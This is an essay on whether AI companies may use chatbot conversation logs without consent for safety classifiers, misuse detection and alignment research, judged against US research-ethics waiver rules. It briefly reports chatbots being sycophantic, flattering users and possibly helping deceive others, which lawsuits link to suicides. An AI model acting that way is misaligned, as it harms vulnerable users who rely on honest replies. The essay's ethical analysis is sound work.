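# Using user conversation logs for AI safety training and monitoring without explicit consent

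## How research ethics boards waive consent

Companies that run AI chatbots store each user's messages, the model's replies and the attached account data in a conversation log. They use these logs for safety work, usually without asking each user for explicit consent. They train safety classifiers on some logs so that these models can score messages or conversations for signs of harmful use. They also search live or stored conversations for users who break the rules or plan harm, which is called misuse detection. Their researchers use logs for alignment research, which studies whether a model behaves as intended, including how it treats real users.

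Suppose a novelist has a free account with Claude, a chatbot made by the US company Anthropic, and has switched off the setting that lets the company train models on her chats. She asks how a character might poison a town's water supply. A classifier misclassifies the question as a real plan and flags the conversation for safety review. Under Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company may then use her conversation to improve its detection of usage policy breaches, including by training models for its Safeguards team. An older Anthropic help page, *I would like to input sensitive data into free Claude.ai*, described such models as "trust and safety classifiers".

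Her opt-out setting makes no difference if her conversation is flagged for safety review. The privacy policy that took effect on July 8, 2026, as copied by ConductAtlas, a site that records changes in company terms, states that "Even if you opt-out, we will use Inputs and Outputs for model improvement" in two cases, and a safety flag is one of them. The material can include the entire conversation, so it may contain whatever she mentioned about her own life before the poisoning scene. According to Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), the company uses automated tools to filter or obscure sensitive data.

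Anthropic could offer two justifications for this. It could say that it told her, since the exception is in the published terms. It could also say that a classifier trained only on volunteers' chats would miss the cases that matter most, because a person with a real plan would be the first to switch the setting off. Both replies have some force, but neither establishes consent. Telling people about a use is different from getting their agreement, and the point about bad actors is an argument for going ahead without agreement.

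Researchers who study human beings have argued for half a century about when they can do so without consent. Under written rules in the United States, an institutional review board (IRB) can waive consent for a study only after making five specific findings. Whether these rules legally bind an AI company depends on, among other things, who funds the work and what counts as research. Even when they don't, the same findings can serve as an ethical test of whether the company could justify using chat logs with the reasons a hospital would have to give.

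### Informed consent and the Common Rule

Informed consent is voluntary agreement to a specified use, given after learning its purpose, risks and alternatives. The American rules on it go back to a national commission created by the National Research Act of 1974. The commission's Belmont Report of April 18, 1979, which the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) hosts as *Read the Belmont Report*, bases the duty to seek consent on respect for persons. It says people should have the chance to choose "what shall or shall not happen to them". The commissioners had in mind abuses such as the Tuskegee syphilis study, whose organisers left poor black men untreated long after an effective treatment became generally available.

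The Belmont Report divides consent into information, comprehension and voluntariness. It warns that a hurried or disorganised explanation can impair a person's ability to make an informed choice, even if it includes every relevant fact.

The Common Rule, the federal regulation on research with human subjects (45 CFR 46 subpart A), turned these principles into duties. Its consent provisions (Code of Federal Regulations, 2019) require much more than a user's acceptance of a website's terms. Investigators must explain the study's purpose, duration and procedures, the foreseeable risks and expected benefits, how far the records will stay confidential, and whom to contact with questions. They must make clear that there is no penalty for refusing and that the person can stop at any time. They must also present the most important information first, in language the person understands, and give the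 person an opportunity to discuss it. A consent form may not make anyone give up legal rights.

An institutional review board (IRB), called a research ethics committee in many countries, must approve research on people before it starts. It can grant a waiver of consent, which is a documented decision that a particular study may proceed without consent. Minutes of the board's meetings must record how many members voted for, voted against and abstained, and must summarise any disputed issue and how the members resolved it. The records must be kept for at least three years, and the federal agency concerned may inspect them.

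A board can also alter consent instead of waiving it entirely, by leaving out or changing some of the required explanations.

### The five findings

Before it waives consent under section 46.116(f)(3), the board must find and document that:

1. The study poses no more than minimal risk to the people in it.
2. The researchers could not practicably carry out the study without the waiver.
3. If the study uses identifiable private information or identifiable biological samples, the researchers could not practicably carry it out with the identities removed.
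4. Going without consent will not harm the rights and welfare of the people studied.
5. Where appropriate, those people will receive further relevant information afterwards.

HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) gives legal definitions for two of these terms. A risk is minimal if the expected harm is no more likely and no greater than what people ordinarily encounter in daily life or in routine physical or psychological examinations. Private information is identifiable if the investigator knows, or can readily find out, whose it is. The regulation does not define "practicably", and many arguments about waivers end up being about impracticability, the condition that uses that word.

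A board can waive consent only if all five findings hold. Even if the risk is very low, it cannot waive consent when the researchers could easily have asked for it. The value of the results to the public is not one of the five findings.

Some of the conditions for a waiver are older than the regulation. The Belmont Report allowed researchers to withhold information from subjects only if this was truly necessary to the goals of the study, the undisclosed risks were no more than minimal, and there was an adequate plan for debriefing subjects when appropriate. It also warned against confusing studies that disclosure would ruin with those where it "would simply inconvenience the investigator". But these conditions were for research on people who had at least agreed to take part in something. A full waiver goes further, because its subjects may never know that a study exists.

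Four of the five findings date from the original Common Rule of 1991, and the 2017 revision added the one about identifiable information. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) kept stricter rules for the clinical studies it oversees, with exceptions only for certain life-threatening situations, emergency research and some military operations. It later adopted matching criteria in *Institutional Review Board Waiver or Alteration of Informed Consent*, a final rule published on December 21, 2023 and effective January 22, 2024. The agency had proposed only the four older criteria and added the newer one after asking for comments.

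The FDA's current wording, in eCFR's *Informed Consent of Human Subjects*, follows the Common Rule almost word for word, with "clinical investigation" in place of "research". A board therefore makes the same five findings to waive consent for a drug maker's minimal-risk study as for a federally funded university survey. The match is weak evidence that these are the right criteria, because Congress told the health department in 2016 to harmonise the two sets of rules as far as practicable.

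SACHRP, the committee that advises the US health secretary on protecting research subjects, wrote that institutional review boards "struggle to interpret" whether and how the criteria for waiving consent apply when an investigator wants a full waiver. The wording leaves a lot to judgment, so two conscientious boards could reach different answers on the same study.

Boards cannot grant this waiver for research that poses more than minimal risk. Emergency medicine researchers can use a separate exception for patients who arrive unconscious and need treatment at once, but *Waiving Informed Consent*, guidance from the University of California, San Francisco, describes meeting its conditions as "arduous". Under the FDA's version, the study must offer the patients a prospect of direct benefit. The researchers must consult representatives of the community the patients will come from, and they must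 make the plan and its risks public before they begin. The ordinary waiver requires none of these protections only because the risk is supposed to be so low, so a lot depends on whether the board is right that the risk is minimal.

### A study of old hospital records

A retrospective study of medical records is an ordinary example of research that qualifies for a waiver. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether patients who go home on a Friday return to hospital within a month more often than patients who go home midweek. She asks for the records of 40,000 people who left one hospital between 2005 and 2015, none of whom agreed to the study. The records are clearly private, since the regulation uses a medical record as its example of information that people provide for a specific purpose and can reasonably expect not to be made public.

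The board first considers risk. The study can't affect treatment that is already over, so the main risk is that a patient's diagnosis leaks. If the researcher works on the hospital's secured machines and publishes only totals, the board can reasonably find that this risk is minimal.

Asking the patients for consent would be difficult and expensive, because some left the hospital twenty years ago and many will have moved. A better reason for the waiver is that the patients who answered the investigator's letters would probably differ from those who did not. The frailest, whose return to hospital she most needs to count, would be among the hardest to reach. A study limited to people who consented could therefore give the wrong answer, which is a much more serious problem than inconvenience to the investigator.

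The researcher needs identities because only a name or record number will connect a discharge in March with an admission in April. Once she has matched the records, she can delete the identifiers, and a careful board would insist that she do so. If she had only wanted to count discharges by day of the week, the hospital could have given her a table without names, and the waiver would not meet this requirement.

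The board assesses rights and welfare by checking whether patients would lose anything because they weren't asked for consent. Here, no one loses care, money or a legal claim, and no information about an individual goes to an employer or insurer.

The remaining duty, to inform people afterwards, applies only where appropriate. Under UCSF's guidance, if researchers could not practicably get consent from large numbers of patients for a chart review, it will generally not be appropriate to contact those patients later either. But informing people later may well be appropriate if they were temporarily incapacitated during a study.

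So the study passes. If the researcher instead wanted the records of sixty people who still attend the same clinic every month, the risk would be just as low and the records just as old. But the board would have to refuse the waiver, because she could ask for their consent at their next visit.

Another change directly affects the novelist. Under the Common Rule, an institution may ask people for broad consent, a general permission to store their identifiable information and use it in future research of the kinds it describes to them. If a person refuses, an IRB cannot waive consent for storing that person's identifiable information for research or using it in research, even if the study satisfies all five findings. If the hospital had asked its patients for broad consent, the researcher would have to leave out everyone who refused.

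The training setting in a chatbot account is not broad consent in this sense. A proper request has to describe, among other things, the types of research, the kinds of institution that might carry it out and how long they may keep and use the information. It is also unclear what the novelist refused. She turned off model training in general, under terms that exempted flagged chats from her choice, and she may have had no view about safety classifiers. But she had said no to a closely related question, while most of the hospital's patients had never been asked one. A company that relies on the comparison with research ethics has to explain why her refusal should count for less than a patient's.

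## What AI companies do with conversations and what users have agreed to

The novelist's question about the town's water supply passes through several systems, and possibly several people, before it can help train a classifier. The published terms of OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic, and Google (which makes Gemini) describe most of this process and how much of it a user can refuse.

### From a message to a training example

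The company stores what the user typed and what the chatbot answered. Under OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), which took its current form on September 10, it also collects uploaded files and images, the time of each request, and the user's name, date of birth, payment details, IP address, browser and approximate location. The stored record can therefore link the poisoning question to a named person and her payment details.

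Automated systems then check the conversation. OpenAI uses classifiers, reasoning models, hash-matching and blocklists, according to its *Transparency & content moderation* (2026). Hash-matching compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of files already known to be illegal, so it will almost never flag a novelist's work. The other tools can, because a blocklist catches listed terms whatever the context, while a classifier or a reasoning model (a language model that works through a problem before answering) takes the context into account but may misjudge it.

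OpenAI's policy permits "monitoring any Content submitted or exchanged on our platforms" to prevent fraud, illegal activity and misuse. The clause does not require prior suspicion, and it applies regardless of the user's training setting.

The company can flag a conversation for safety review if a tool finds signs of harm or another person reports the content. Anthropic widened its description of this step in July 2026. ConductAtlas's comparison of the old and new texts shows that the earlier clause on reusing flagged material covered content flagged for possible breaches of the usage policy. The new clause also covers content flagged as harmful, which could include a chat in which a user talks about her own despair without breaking any rule.

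A person may then read the conversation. OpenAI says its team "may review flagged content", so some automated decisions could stand without human review. According to OpenAI's help page on consumer data, as it stood in early December 2026, authorised staff and outside contractors may open a user's content to investigate abuse or a security incident, to provide support or fix a fault, to handle legal matters, or to improve the models. Of these four reasons, only the last depends on the user's training setting. OpenAI says it logs every access and requires people to complete security and privacy training before they get access.

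If OpenAI decides that a user broke its rules, it can warn her, limit her access or close her account, taking into account how serious the breach is and whether she has broken the rules before. It "may notify" her of its reasons, and she can appeal by email. Under its US policy, OpenAI may also share personal data with government authorities if it determines, in its sole discretion, that someone has violated its terms or the law. Anthropic's policy allows disclosure where the company believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary for purposes such as preventing serious harm to a person or to property.

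Developers can also use the conversation as training data. They train a classifier on examples with labels, such as "harmful" or "harmless", adjusting it until its scores agree with the labels. A flagged chapter outline is a valuable example if someone has read it and correctly labelled it harmless, because it resembles a threat but isn't one. If developers use the original mistaken flag as the label, the classifier may learn to flag more novelists.

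According to the policy text that ConductAtlas copied, Anthropic separates flagged content from the user's ID before training on it. The company uses this material to train both "classification and generative models", meaning models that score text and models that produce it. Anthropic may reconnect the content to the user later if it needs to enforce its terms.

Researchers can also use logs. OpenAI lists research among its purposes for personal data, and Anthropic added "broader research on AI-related topics such as the societal impacts of AI" in its July 2026 text. Anthropic also says it may publish aggregated, de-identified or anonymised findings from its AI safety research and from studies of how people use its services.

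### Three uses of the same text

A single conversation could serve all three uses. They differ in what the company wants from the text, who sees it and whether there are any consequences for the person who wrote it.

In misuse detection, the company tries to find a particular user and stop her. Software scans conversations first, and people may read what it flags. The company may then warn the user, close her account or, in the worst case, report her to the police. If the company gets it wrong, the user whose conversation it was suffers the consequences.

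Classifier training uses a conversation to improve how future ones are classified. The text goes into a training system, and whoever labels it may have to read it. The novelist isn't told, and her account status doesn't change as a result. The training affects all users by changing which of them the classifier flags.

Alignment researchers might use conversations to learn how often a model flatters a user who describes a foolish plan, or whether it helps someone deceive a relative. They can read the conversations themselves or have another model read them and report only totals. The research doesn't need to produce findings about any individual user, although it may change how a chatbot later behaves toward that user.

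Misuse detection differs from the other two uses because the investigator is interested in a particular person. A hospital researcher who studies old records has no interest in any single patient, just as someone who trains a classifier or studies flattery has no interest in any single user. The comparison to records research is therefore much stronger for those two uses.

If a conversation is flagged for safety review, Anthropic's terms let the company use it to detect harmful content, enforce its policies and "advance AI safety research", even if the user has opted out of training. Anthropic's help page on training doesn't mention the research, so a user who read only that page could reasonably think that her flagged chat would go only to the people who police the service.

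Anthropic's policy is now dated September 10, 2026. According to a machine-written summary by ConductAtlas, the latest changes mostly concern South Korean users, and the exception for flagged chats remains.

### What the settings control

OpenAI trains its models on ordinary users' conversations unless they opt out. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* (2026), the opt-out applies only to new conversations. The page makes no exception for flagged chats, which looks more generous than Anthropic's terms, but it is unclear whether the promise not to use new conversations to "train our models" covers safety classifiers. Opting out also doesn't prevent monitoring or stop staff from opening a conversation to investigate abuse.

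If a user turns off Anthropic's model training setting, the company stops using both her earlier and her new chats for future training, according to its *How long do you store my data?*. Training runs already under way will still include her chats, and Anthropic does not remove them from finished models.

A user who has opted out of training can also undo that choice by accident when she gives feedback. If she clicks thumbs-down under a reply from Claude, Anthropic stores the entire conversation for up to five years and may train models on it after removing her user ID. OpenAI likewise says in its policy for European users that it uses content for training if the setting is on "or if you provide feedback".

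Google's Keep Activity setting for Gemini is on by default, according to DeleteMe, a firm that sells data-removal services. Google says it doesn't use new chats to train its AI models when the setting is off. But Google (2026) told users in its privacy hub, as of May 5, 2026, that it still used their chats to reply to them and to "help protect Google, our users, and the public", including with help from human reviewers. Turning the setting off also doesn't stop Google from processing chats to create anonymised data for improving its services.

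| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training setting by default | On | On | On |
| What opting out stops | Training on new conversations | Future training on old and new conversations | Training on new conversations |
| What opting out does not stop | Monitoring; human access for abuse, support and legal matters | Use of flagged or reported chats, including for training | Human review for protection; creation of anonymised data |
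| Ordinary storage | Until the user deletes, then up to 30 days | Until the user deletes, then up to 30 days; up to 5 years, de-identified, if training is on | Automatic deletion after 3 to 36 months, or none, as the user chooses; 72 hours if Keep Activity is off |
| Storage after a flag or human review | No fixed limit for banned content or accounts | Up to 2 years for text, 7 for scores | Up to 3 years for chats that reviewers have read |

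The Gemini times come from Notebookcheck, a technology site that quotes Google's privacy hub. Google disconnects chats from users' accounts before reviewers see them, and it does not delete those chats when users clear their history. OpenAI has a similar rule for conversations that it has de-identified and separated from an account for training. This separation protects users' privacy, but it also takes away their ordinary means of having the conversations deleted.

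Anthropic's retention periods of two and seven years matter most for the novelist. The longer storage begins when an automated system flags a chat as a violation, and no person has to confirm the flag. A mistaken flag could therefore keep her chapter outline on file for two years. Anthropic could then keep the score for another five years after deleting the text, when nobody could reread the conversation to check whether the score was fair.

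All of this applies to consumer accounts. OpenAI doesn't train on content from its business, education and healthcare workspaces, or from software that other firms build on its models, unless the organisation agrees to share it. Anthropic's July 2026 changes also excluded its Team and Enterprise plans and its developer platform, according to its *Updates to our Privacy Policy* (2026). On Google work and school accounts, the organisation's administrator controls the settings.

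If the novelist also works for a publisher and asks the same question on her office account, she may get much better protection from training. She won't have chosen this protection herself, because her employer agreed to the contract. The administrators of a business ChatGPT account may also be able to see her content. These companies can run a chatbot without training on the customer's conversations by default, since they already do so for customers with bargaining power.

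### Anthropic's change of default in 2025

Anthropic used to train Claude only on the chats of people who had switched training on. In August 2025 it announced that it would use chats unless people switched training off. Wheeler (2025) reported this change in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, written for Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks changes in companies' terms. Anthropic emailed its users about the change, which it planned to start on September 28 and later postponed to October 8.

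People who left training on also agreed to let Anthropic keep their new and resumed chats for up to five years, while those who declined stayed under the existing 30-day rule (AiNews, 2025). Anthropic gave safety as one reason for the change, saying that more data would make its systems for detecting harmful content more accurate and "less likely to flag harmless conversations". It also expected Claude to get better at coding, analysis and reasoning.

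The novelist might well benefit from a more accurate classifier. But that benefit can't justify the whole change, because the same setting also supplies data for making a commercial product better at coding. A user who is happy to help improve the classifier but not the product's coding has no way to agree to only one.

An earlier version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy*, from when the company trained only on volunteers' chats, already allowed it to use conversations flagged for safety review. The 2025 change made training on unflagged chats the default, where previously users had to volunteer them.

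### Project Lily

Most of these terms describe what a company may do, rather than what it actually does. In *Inside 'Project Lily'*, Cox (2026) reported for the news site 404 Media that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real users' ChatGPT conversations, work known internally as Project Lily. The report drew on leaked internal documents and real prompts obtained in September 2026.

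The contractors rated and criticised ChatGPT's replies so that OpenAI could improve them. They could see whole conversations, some containing sensitive personal information. Internal documents show that they trained the chatbot to stop presenting itself as human and to be less sycophantic, or less inclined to flatter users and agree with them. Plaintiffs in several lawsuits blame an older model's sycophancy for users' suicides, so this was safety work as well as product improvement.

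The contractors did not see usernames. OpenAI told 404 Media that it tries to remove personal information before the conversations reach them, but acknowledged that sensitive details can still get through. According to *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI's own page on its filtering software says it can miss uncommon identifiers. Above the prompt, contractors could also see a summary of what ChatGPT remembered about the user, which sometimes included what they had used the chatbot for before and where in the world they might live.

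That summary can help identify the person who asked a question that could otherwise have come from almost anyone. If a question about a custody hearing appears under a note that the user teaches at a primary school in a particular region and has been asking about a rare illness, a neighbour could recognise her.

404 Media asked OpenAI where it had told users that people might read their chats. Constantin recounts that the company did not answer until after publication, when it pointed to a help page. On its current help page about consumer data, OpenAI tells users that people may access their chats. It lists improving model performance as one reason, unless the user has opted out, and asks users not to enter sensitive information that they "would not want reviewed or used".

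By that account, Project Lily should not have included anyone who had turned training off. This differs from the safety exception, which applies even to people who have turned it off. Project Lily still better illustrates what people may not realise about the default. Outside contractors read the conversations to rate the quality of replies, and the conversations were not limited to those of suspected poisoners.

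Anthropic confirmed to 404 Media that it also uses human reviewers. Constantin adds that the company limits review to users who have the training setting on and removes account identifiers first. Google shows Gemini users a line saying that humans review some saved chats. Of the three companies, Google comes closest to telling people at the moment when the information might change what they type.

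### Whether accepting the terms is informed consent

A company could say that anyone who keeps using the chatbot has accepted its published terms. Informed consent would also require the user to understand those terms and agree freely to a specified use of their conversations.

Accepting terms of service meets the disclosure requirement of informed consent better than it meets the others. OpenAI tells users what it collects, that it monitors content, who may open their conversations and whom to contact with questions. A hospital researcher would have to disclose at least as much, and would also have to describe the foreseeable risks. OpenAI says less about risks. It warns that no transmission over the internet is fully secure, but users have to infer the risk specific to safety monitoring from the existence of an appeals procedure. That risk is that software mistakes a writer's fiction for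 a real plan and she loses her account.

The Common Rule requires investigators to present the most important information first, whereas OpenAI's US policy puts its clause on monitoring content under the eighth of nine listed purposes, after advertising, direct marketing and matching users' phone contacts.

In *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), Jennifer King and colleagues at Stanford University analyzed the privacy policies of six American developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI), using a coding scheme based mainly on California's consumer privacy law. All six appeared to train on users' chats by default, and some kept the data indefinitely. Four appeared to include children's chats. The researchers also concluded that the policies often lacked essential information about the companies' practices. Because they studied documents, they couldn't establish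 what happens inside the companies. That limitation matters little for the question of consent, since the documents are what users are supposed to have agreed to.

Even a careful reader could be misled by Anthropic's summary of its July 2026 policy changes. The company listed new details on connected apps, identity checks, research studies, marketing, data sharing and legal grounds, but left out the wider clause on flagged content. It ended by telling users that "you can control whether your conversations are used to improve Anthropic's AI models". That is true of most chats but contradicts the policy on flagged ones. The company did encourage users to read the full policy.

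There is less evidence about what users understand. Cox asked someone who works with the prompts whether ChatGPT users know that humans are reading their chats. The person said "No" and doubted that users would imagine a contractor analysing their conversations. This is weak evidence, because it is one worker's guess about hundreds of millions of users.

The layout of the terms is a stronger reason for doubt. To work out what will happen to her poisoning scene, the novelist has to combine Anthropic's privacy policy with two help pages, one on training and one on storage. She also has to notice that the switch that appears to stop training doesn't stop it in her case. Anthropic's private mode can mislead users in a similar way. The company says it does not use incognito chats "to improve Claude", and a user could easily think this covers safety classifiers, which are separate models.

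Patients misunderstand consent forms too, so a defender of the companies could fairly ask why chatbot users need to understand what they agree to any better. One difference is that an investigator has to give each patient a chance to discuss the study before agreeing. The novelist gets an email address, which most people will think of using only after something has gone wrong.

The terms are vague. "Conduct research" and "advance AI safety research" could describe either counting how many chats mention poison or closely reading one woman's conversations over several months. Even a request for broad consent would have to be more specific.

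Companies also change their terms. Anthropic lists six sets of changes to its privacy policy between February 2025 and July 2026, some of them minor. According to its *Europe privacy policy* (2026), OpenAI announces changes by posting the new version on the policy's page unless the law requires some other notice. On the companies' theory, a person who accepted the terms in 2024 and has kept chatting has also agreed to the changes written since then.

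The companies' best reply is that nobody has to use a chatbot. Safety monitoring is a published condition of the service, much like the cameras in a bank, and anyone who dislikes it can go elsewhere.

A novelist who switches between the three companies can't avoid safety review, though its form differs from one company to another. If she has the equipment and skill, she could instead run a freely downloadable model on her own computer, where no company would see her chats.

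The comparison with a bank supports some uses better than others. Security cameras would soon be useless if customers could switch them off, and an AI company similarly can't sensibly let users decline misuse detection. But customers who accept cameras for catching robbers haven't agreed to let the bank keep the footage for two years to train software, or lend it to researchers who study how people queue. A hospital patient can also refuse to join a study and still receive treatment, while the novelist can't refuse the reuse of her flagged chats and still use Claude.

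The companies that offer users a choice haven't always presented it neutrally. Field's *Anthropic will start training its AI models on chat transcripts* describes the notice that existing Claude users saw in 2025, which had a large "Accept" button and, in smaller print, a training switch already set to "On". A user who pressed the button to get back to her work allowed Anthropic to train on her chats and keep them for up to five years. Although she had technically made a choice, a researcher who recruited patients with a similar form would have trouble getting approval from an institutional review board.

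In its policy for Europe, OpenAI justifies training and much of its monitoring by its legitimate interests, a legal ground that doesn't require users' consent.

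## Whether this work counts as research

The Common Rule requires consent only for research on human subjects, so a company needs a waiver only for such research. If Anthropic asked an institutional review board to waive consent for training a classifier on the novelist's chat, the board would first decide whether the training was research. If it wasn't, the board would not need to make the five findings.

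### The legal definition

The Code of Federal Regulations (2020) defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge", including development, testing and evaluation for that purpose. Whether work meets this definition does not depend on whether the company calls the team doing it a research team.

A human subject is a living person about whom an investigator obtains data through intervention or interaction, or obtains identifiable private information. Studying stored logs therefore involves human subjects only if the conversations are identifiable, but changing how a chatbot treats certain users to see how they react involves human subjects even if the investigator never learns their names.

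The Common Rule covers such research only if a federal agency conducts or funds it, or if the institution has committed to following the rule. Most universities apply it to all their studies of people, whoever pays, according to *Citizen Scientists as Human Subjects*. Federal rules also cover privately funded studies that collect data for products regulated by the FDA or the Environmental Protection Agency. A study that an AI company funds on its own users will usually fall outside all of these rules.

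President Clinton and the federal Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments both wanted to close this gap. But as *The Facebook study and the Common Rule* recounts, the prevailing view has been that extending the rule to all research on people would be cumbersome and impractical to enforce, and that most of the added studies would pose little risk. This argument is about the burden of enforcement, and it doesn't show that a company's users have a weaker claim to be asked for consent than a university's research subjects do.

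Some research on people is also exempt from the consent requirement. Section 46.104(d)(4) of eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects* (2018) exempts several kinds of secondary research, which reuses information that people gave for another purpose. Parts of the exemption cover public information, health data already under US medical privacy rules, and certain federal records. A chatbot company would more likely rely on the part for investigators who record information so that it doesn't readily identify anyone, directly or through linked identifiers. They must also not contact the people the information is about or try to re-identify them.

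A researcher who used software to count flattering replies in a million old chats, and kept only the totals, could probably meet these conditions. She would then need neither consent nor a waiver, even with a federal grant. Companies can fairly point out that the rules would let a good deal of alignment research proceed without asking anyone. Anthropic's treatment of flagged chats fits the exemption less well, because the company keeps the option of reconnecting a chat to its author.

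### Research and practice

The Belmont Report separates research from practice. Practice aims to help a particular patient and has a reasonable expectation of success, while research tests a hypothesis to add to general knowledge. The report says that a single activity can involve both, and that any element of research is enough to require review.

A patient can ordinarily assume that her doctor is choosing a treatment for her benefit. A researcher also wants an answer that will help other people, so he has to ask for her consent. The novelist's flagged chat is closer to the researcher's case because, although Claude's answer was meant to help her, the company reuses her question mainly to protect others. That alone doesn't make the reuse research, since the commissioners noted that medical practice also sometimes benefits someone else, as blood donation does.

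Nancy Kass, Ruth Faden and colleagues argued in 2013 that the distinction between research and treatment is a poor guide to which activities need ethical oversight. They were writing about learning health systems, in which hospitals continually use patients' records to improve care. A doctor can move all her patients to a treatment with little evidence behind it without research review, but if she systematically compares two standard treatments, she may need an ethics board's approval and each patient's consent. The rules can therefore require more oversight for a harmless study than for risky care.

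Chatbot companies present the same problem. Misuse detection looks the least like research, even though it can lead to a user losing her account or being visited by the police. Publishing a count of flattering replies has almost no effect on anyone, but it looks the most like research.

Faden, Kass and colleagues proposed judging all learning activities by a common set of obligations. Hospitals would have to respect patients' rights and dignity, avoid imposing non-clinical risks, and work against unequal care. Patients would have a duty to contribute to learning, which in some low-risk cases could make specific consent unnecessary. But patients owe this duty to a health system with heavy obligations towards them, including giving each of them the best care it can, which weakens the case for applying it to an AI company's users. The novelist's contract with Anthropic contains no comparable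 obligations, and the company can keep what it learns from her chats to itself.

### Quality improvement, security and public health

Hospitals already do a lot of work with patients' records, without consent, that isn't treated as research. The Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), which oversees the Common Rule for the US health department, gives examples in its *Quality Improvement Activities FAQs*. In one, a group of hospitals introduces a procedure known to reduce prescription errors, then checks patients' charts to see whether errors have fallen. Federal rules require neither a review board's approval nor the patients' consent for this work. The University of Illinois' *Quality Improvement/Quality Assurance (QI/QA)* says the same interpretation can apply outside health care.

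By analogy, Anthropic could check past conversations to see whether its current classifier wrongly flags fiction. But the work has to stay within the purpose of quality improvement. If a hospital introduces an untested treatment partly to establish scientific evidence of how well it works, OHRP says the project may also be research on human subjects. *IRB Quality Improvement*, guidance from the University of Tennessee at Chattanooga, lists further signs of research, such as randomisation, a rigid protocol and more than minimal risk. A new classifier is untested, so the hospital example applies less clearly to its developers than to staff who check an existing one.

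An intention to publish doesn't settle whether a project is research. OHRP points out that people also publish accounts of ordinary improvements, and that a project can be research even if nobody plans to publish it. *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows how closely improvement and research can mix. The researchers sampled 60 of the 59,316 conversations in a Chinese matchmaking platform's operational logs and tested whether scores for conversational quality predicted a sale. The results helped the platform redesign its scoring, but the researchers also recommended the method to everyone who evaluates dialogue systems. An American review board would have good reason to call this second aim research.

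Security monitoring gives companies more freedom to act against individuals. A bank checks every card payment for fraud without asking customers each time, and can block a card within seconds. European data protection law recognises preventing fraud as a legitimate interest, but only for processing strictly necessary to prevent it. A company can use this comparison to defend scanning everyone's messages for planned poisonings, but not to defend keeping the novelist's chat for a study of how writers use chatbots.

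The bank comparison also gives some support to classifier training, because banks build fraud detectors from customers' past transactions. But a card payment shows an amount, a time and a shop, whereas a flagged chat might show that the user is afraid of her husband. The necessity test should therefore be stricter for chats, and a company should have to explain why invented examples or volunteers' conversations wouldn't be enough.

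Public health surveillance comes closest to what companies say about safety, since health departments collect reports of disease without consent to protect everybody. Section 46.102(l)(2) of the Common Rule excludes this work from the definition of research. In its draft guidance on surveillance (2018), OHRP breaks the exclusion into three tests:

1. The activity must be public health surveillance, which OHRP ties directly to decisions or action by a health authority.
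2. A public health authority must conduct, support, request, order, require or authorise it.
3. It must go no further than the authority needs to identify, monitor, assess or investigate a health problem.

A chatbot company acting on its own fails the second test, however useful its work is. It could pass if a health department asked it to report something like a sudden rise in conversations about a contaminated drug. In that case, a public body with a legal mandate would have decided that the information was needed.

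Under the World Health Organization's 2017 guidelines on ethical issues in public health surveillance, informed consent isn't ethically required when officials need complete and reliable data and the relevant protections are in place. Officials must have a legitimate public health purpose, look for possible harms in advance and disclose them, secure identifiable data, and communicate the results to the people who need them. They should not share identifiable data with agencies likely to use it against individuals.

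Misuse detection conflicts with this last condition because its purpose is to act on individuals. A company that cites public health to justify reading everyone's chats would have to give up misuse detection, which is probably the part of the work it values most. The comparison with public health fits much better when a company counts how many users show signs of despair, provided it also tells the public what it found.

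### One archive for three uses

Suppose a company holds 50,000 flagged conversations about poisons, including the novelist's. Its investigators search them for users who really plan to poison someone, and close forty accounts. The investigators want to know what these particular users intend, and their job is done once they have acted on what they find. This is operational work, and it would be odd to call it research just because it is systematic.

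On Tuesday, engineers use the same 50,000 conversations to train a classifier. The classifier has to work on conversations it hasn't seen, but this kind of generalisation isn't what the regulation means by "generalizable knowledge". The engineers may end up with a better filter but no finding that anyone else could use. If they also compare several training methods to learn which works best for classifiers of this kind, that comparison starts to look like research, even though the conversations and the engineers are the same.

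On Wednesday, a third team uses the archive to write a paper on how people disguise violent plans as fiction. The study is a systematic investigation meant to inform other developers and scholars, so it meets the definition of research. If the researchers can readily find out who wrote the chats, it is also human subjects research.

OHRP's approach to surveillance data supports dividing the work like this. OHRP considers each component of a mixed project separately, and says that anyone who reanalyses surveillance data for another scientific purpose should check whether the Common Rule applies to the new analysis. By that reasoning, Wednesday's team should check too, even if the company collected the chats for security.

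The weakness of this approach is that it depends on purpose, and usually only the company can say what its purpose was. Wednesday's team could write the same analysis as an internal memo and call it product improvement. The analysis might still be research under OHRP's reading, but nobody outside the company would know it existed. The novelist wouldn't notice any difference between the three days, because her conversation stays in the archive throughout and nobody contacts her when its legal description changes.

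### The Facebook experiment

A Facebook experiment from January 2012 raised the question of whether a company's work with user data counts as research. For one week, Facebook changed what 689,003 people saw in their News Feed, the page where users read their friends' posts. Adam Kramer of Facebook published the results in 2014 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) with Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, who were at Cornell University at the time of the experiment.

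The team ran two parallel experiments. In one, Facebook hid some posts containing positive words, and in the other it hid some containing negative words. Each affected post had a 10% to 90% chance of being hidden on a given viewing, depending on the user. Control groups lost a similar proportion of posts at random. Software counted the emotional words, so the researchers never read the text.

When Facebook showed people fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own posts fell by 0.1 percentage points, or one word in a thousand, and the share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. When it hid negative posts instead, the share of negative words fell by 0.07 points and the share of positive words rose by 0.06. The researchers concluded that emotions can spread between people without face-to-face contact.

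Facebook's experiment clearly fits the definition of research, because the team had hypotheses and control groups and addressed an open question in psychology. The team also changed what people saw, so the exemption for reusing existing records would not have applied. Kramer and his co-authors also described the experiment as one of Facebook's routine tests of its ranking system, in this case to see whether emotional posts are more engaging. Both descriptions could be true, so a company can't exempt its work from research ethics just by showing that the work also had a business purpose.

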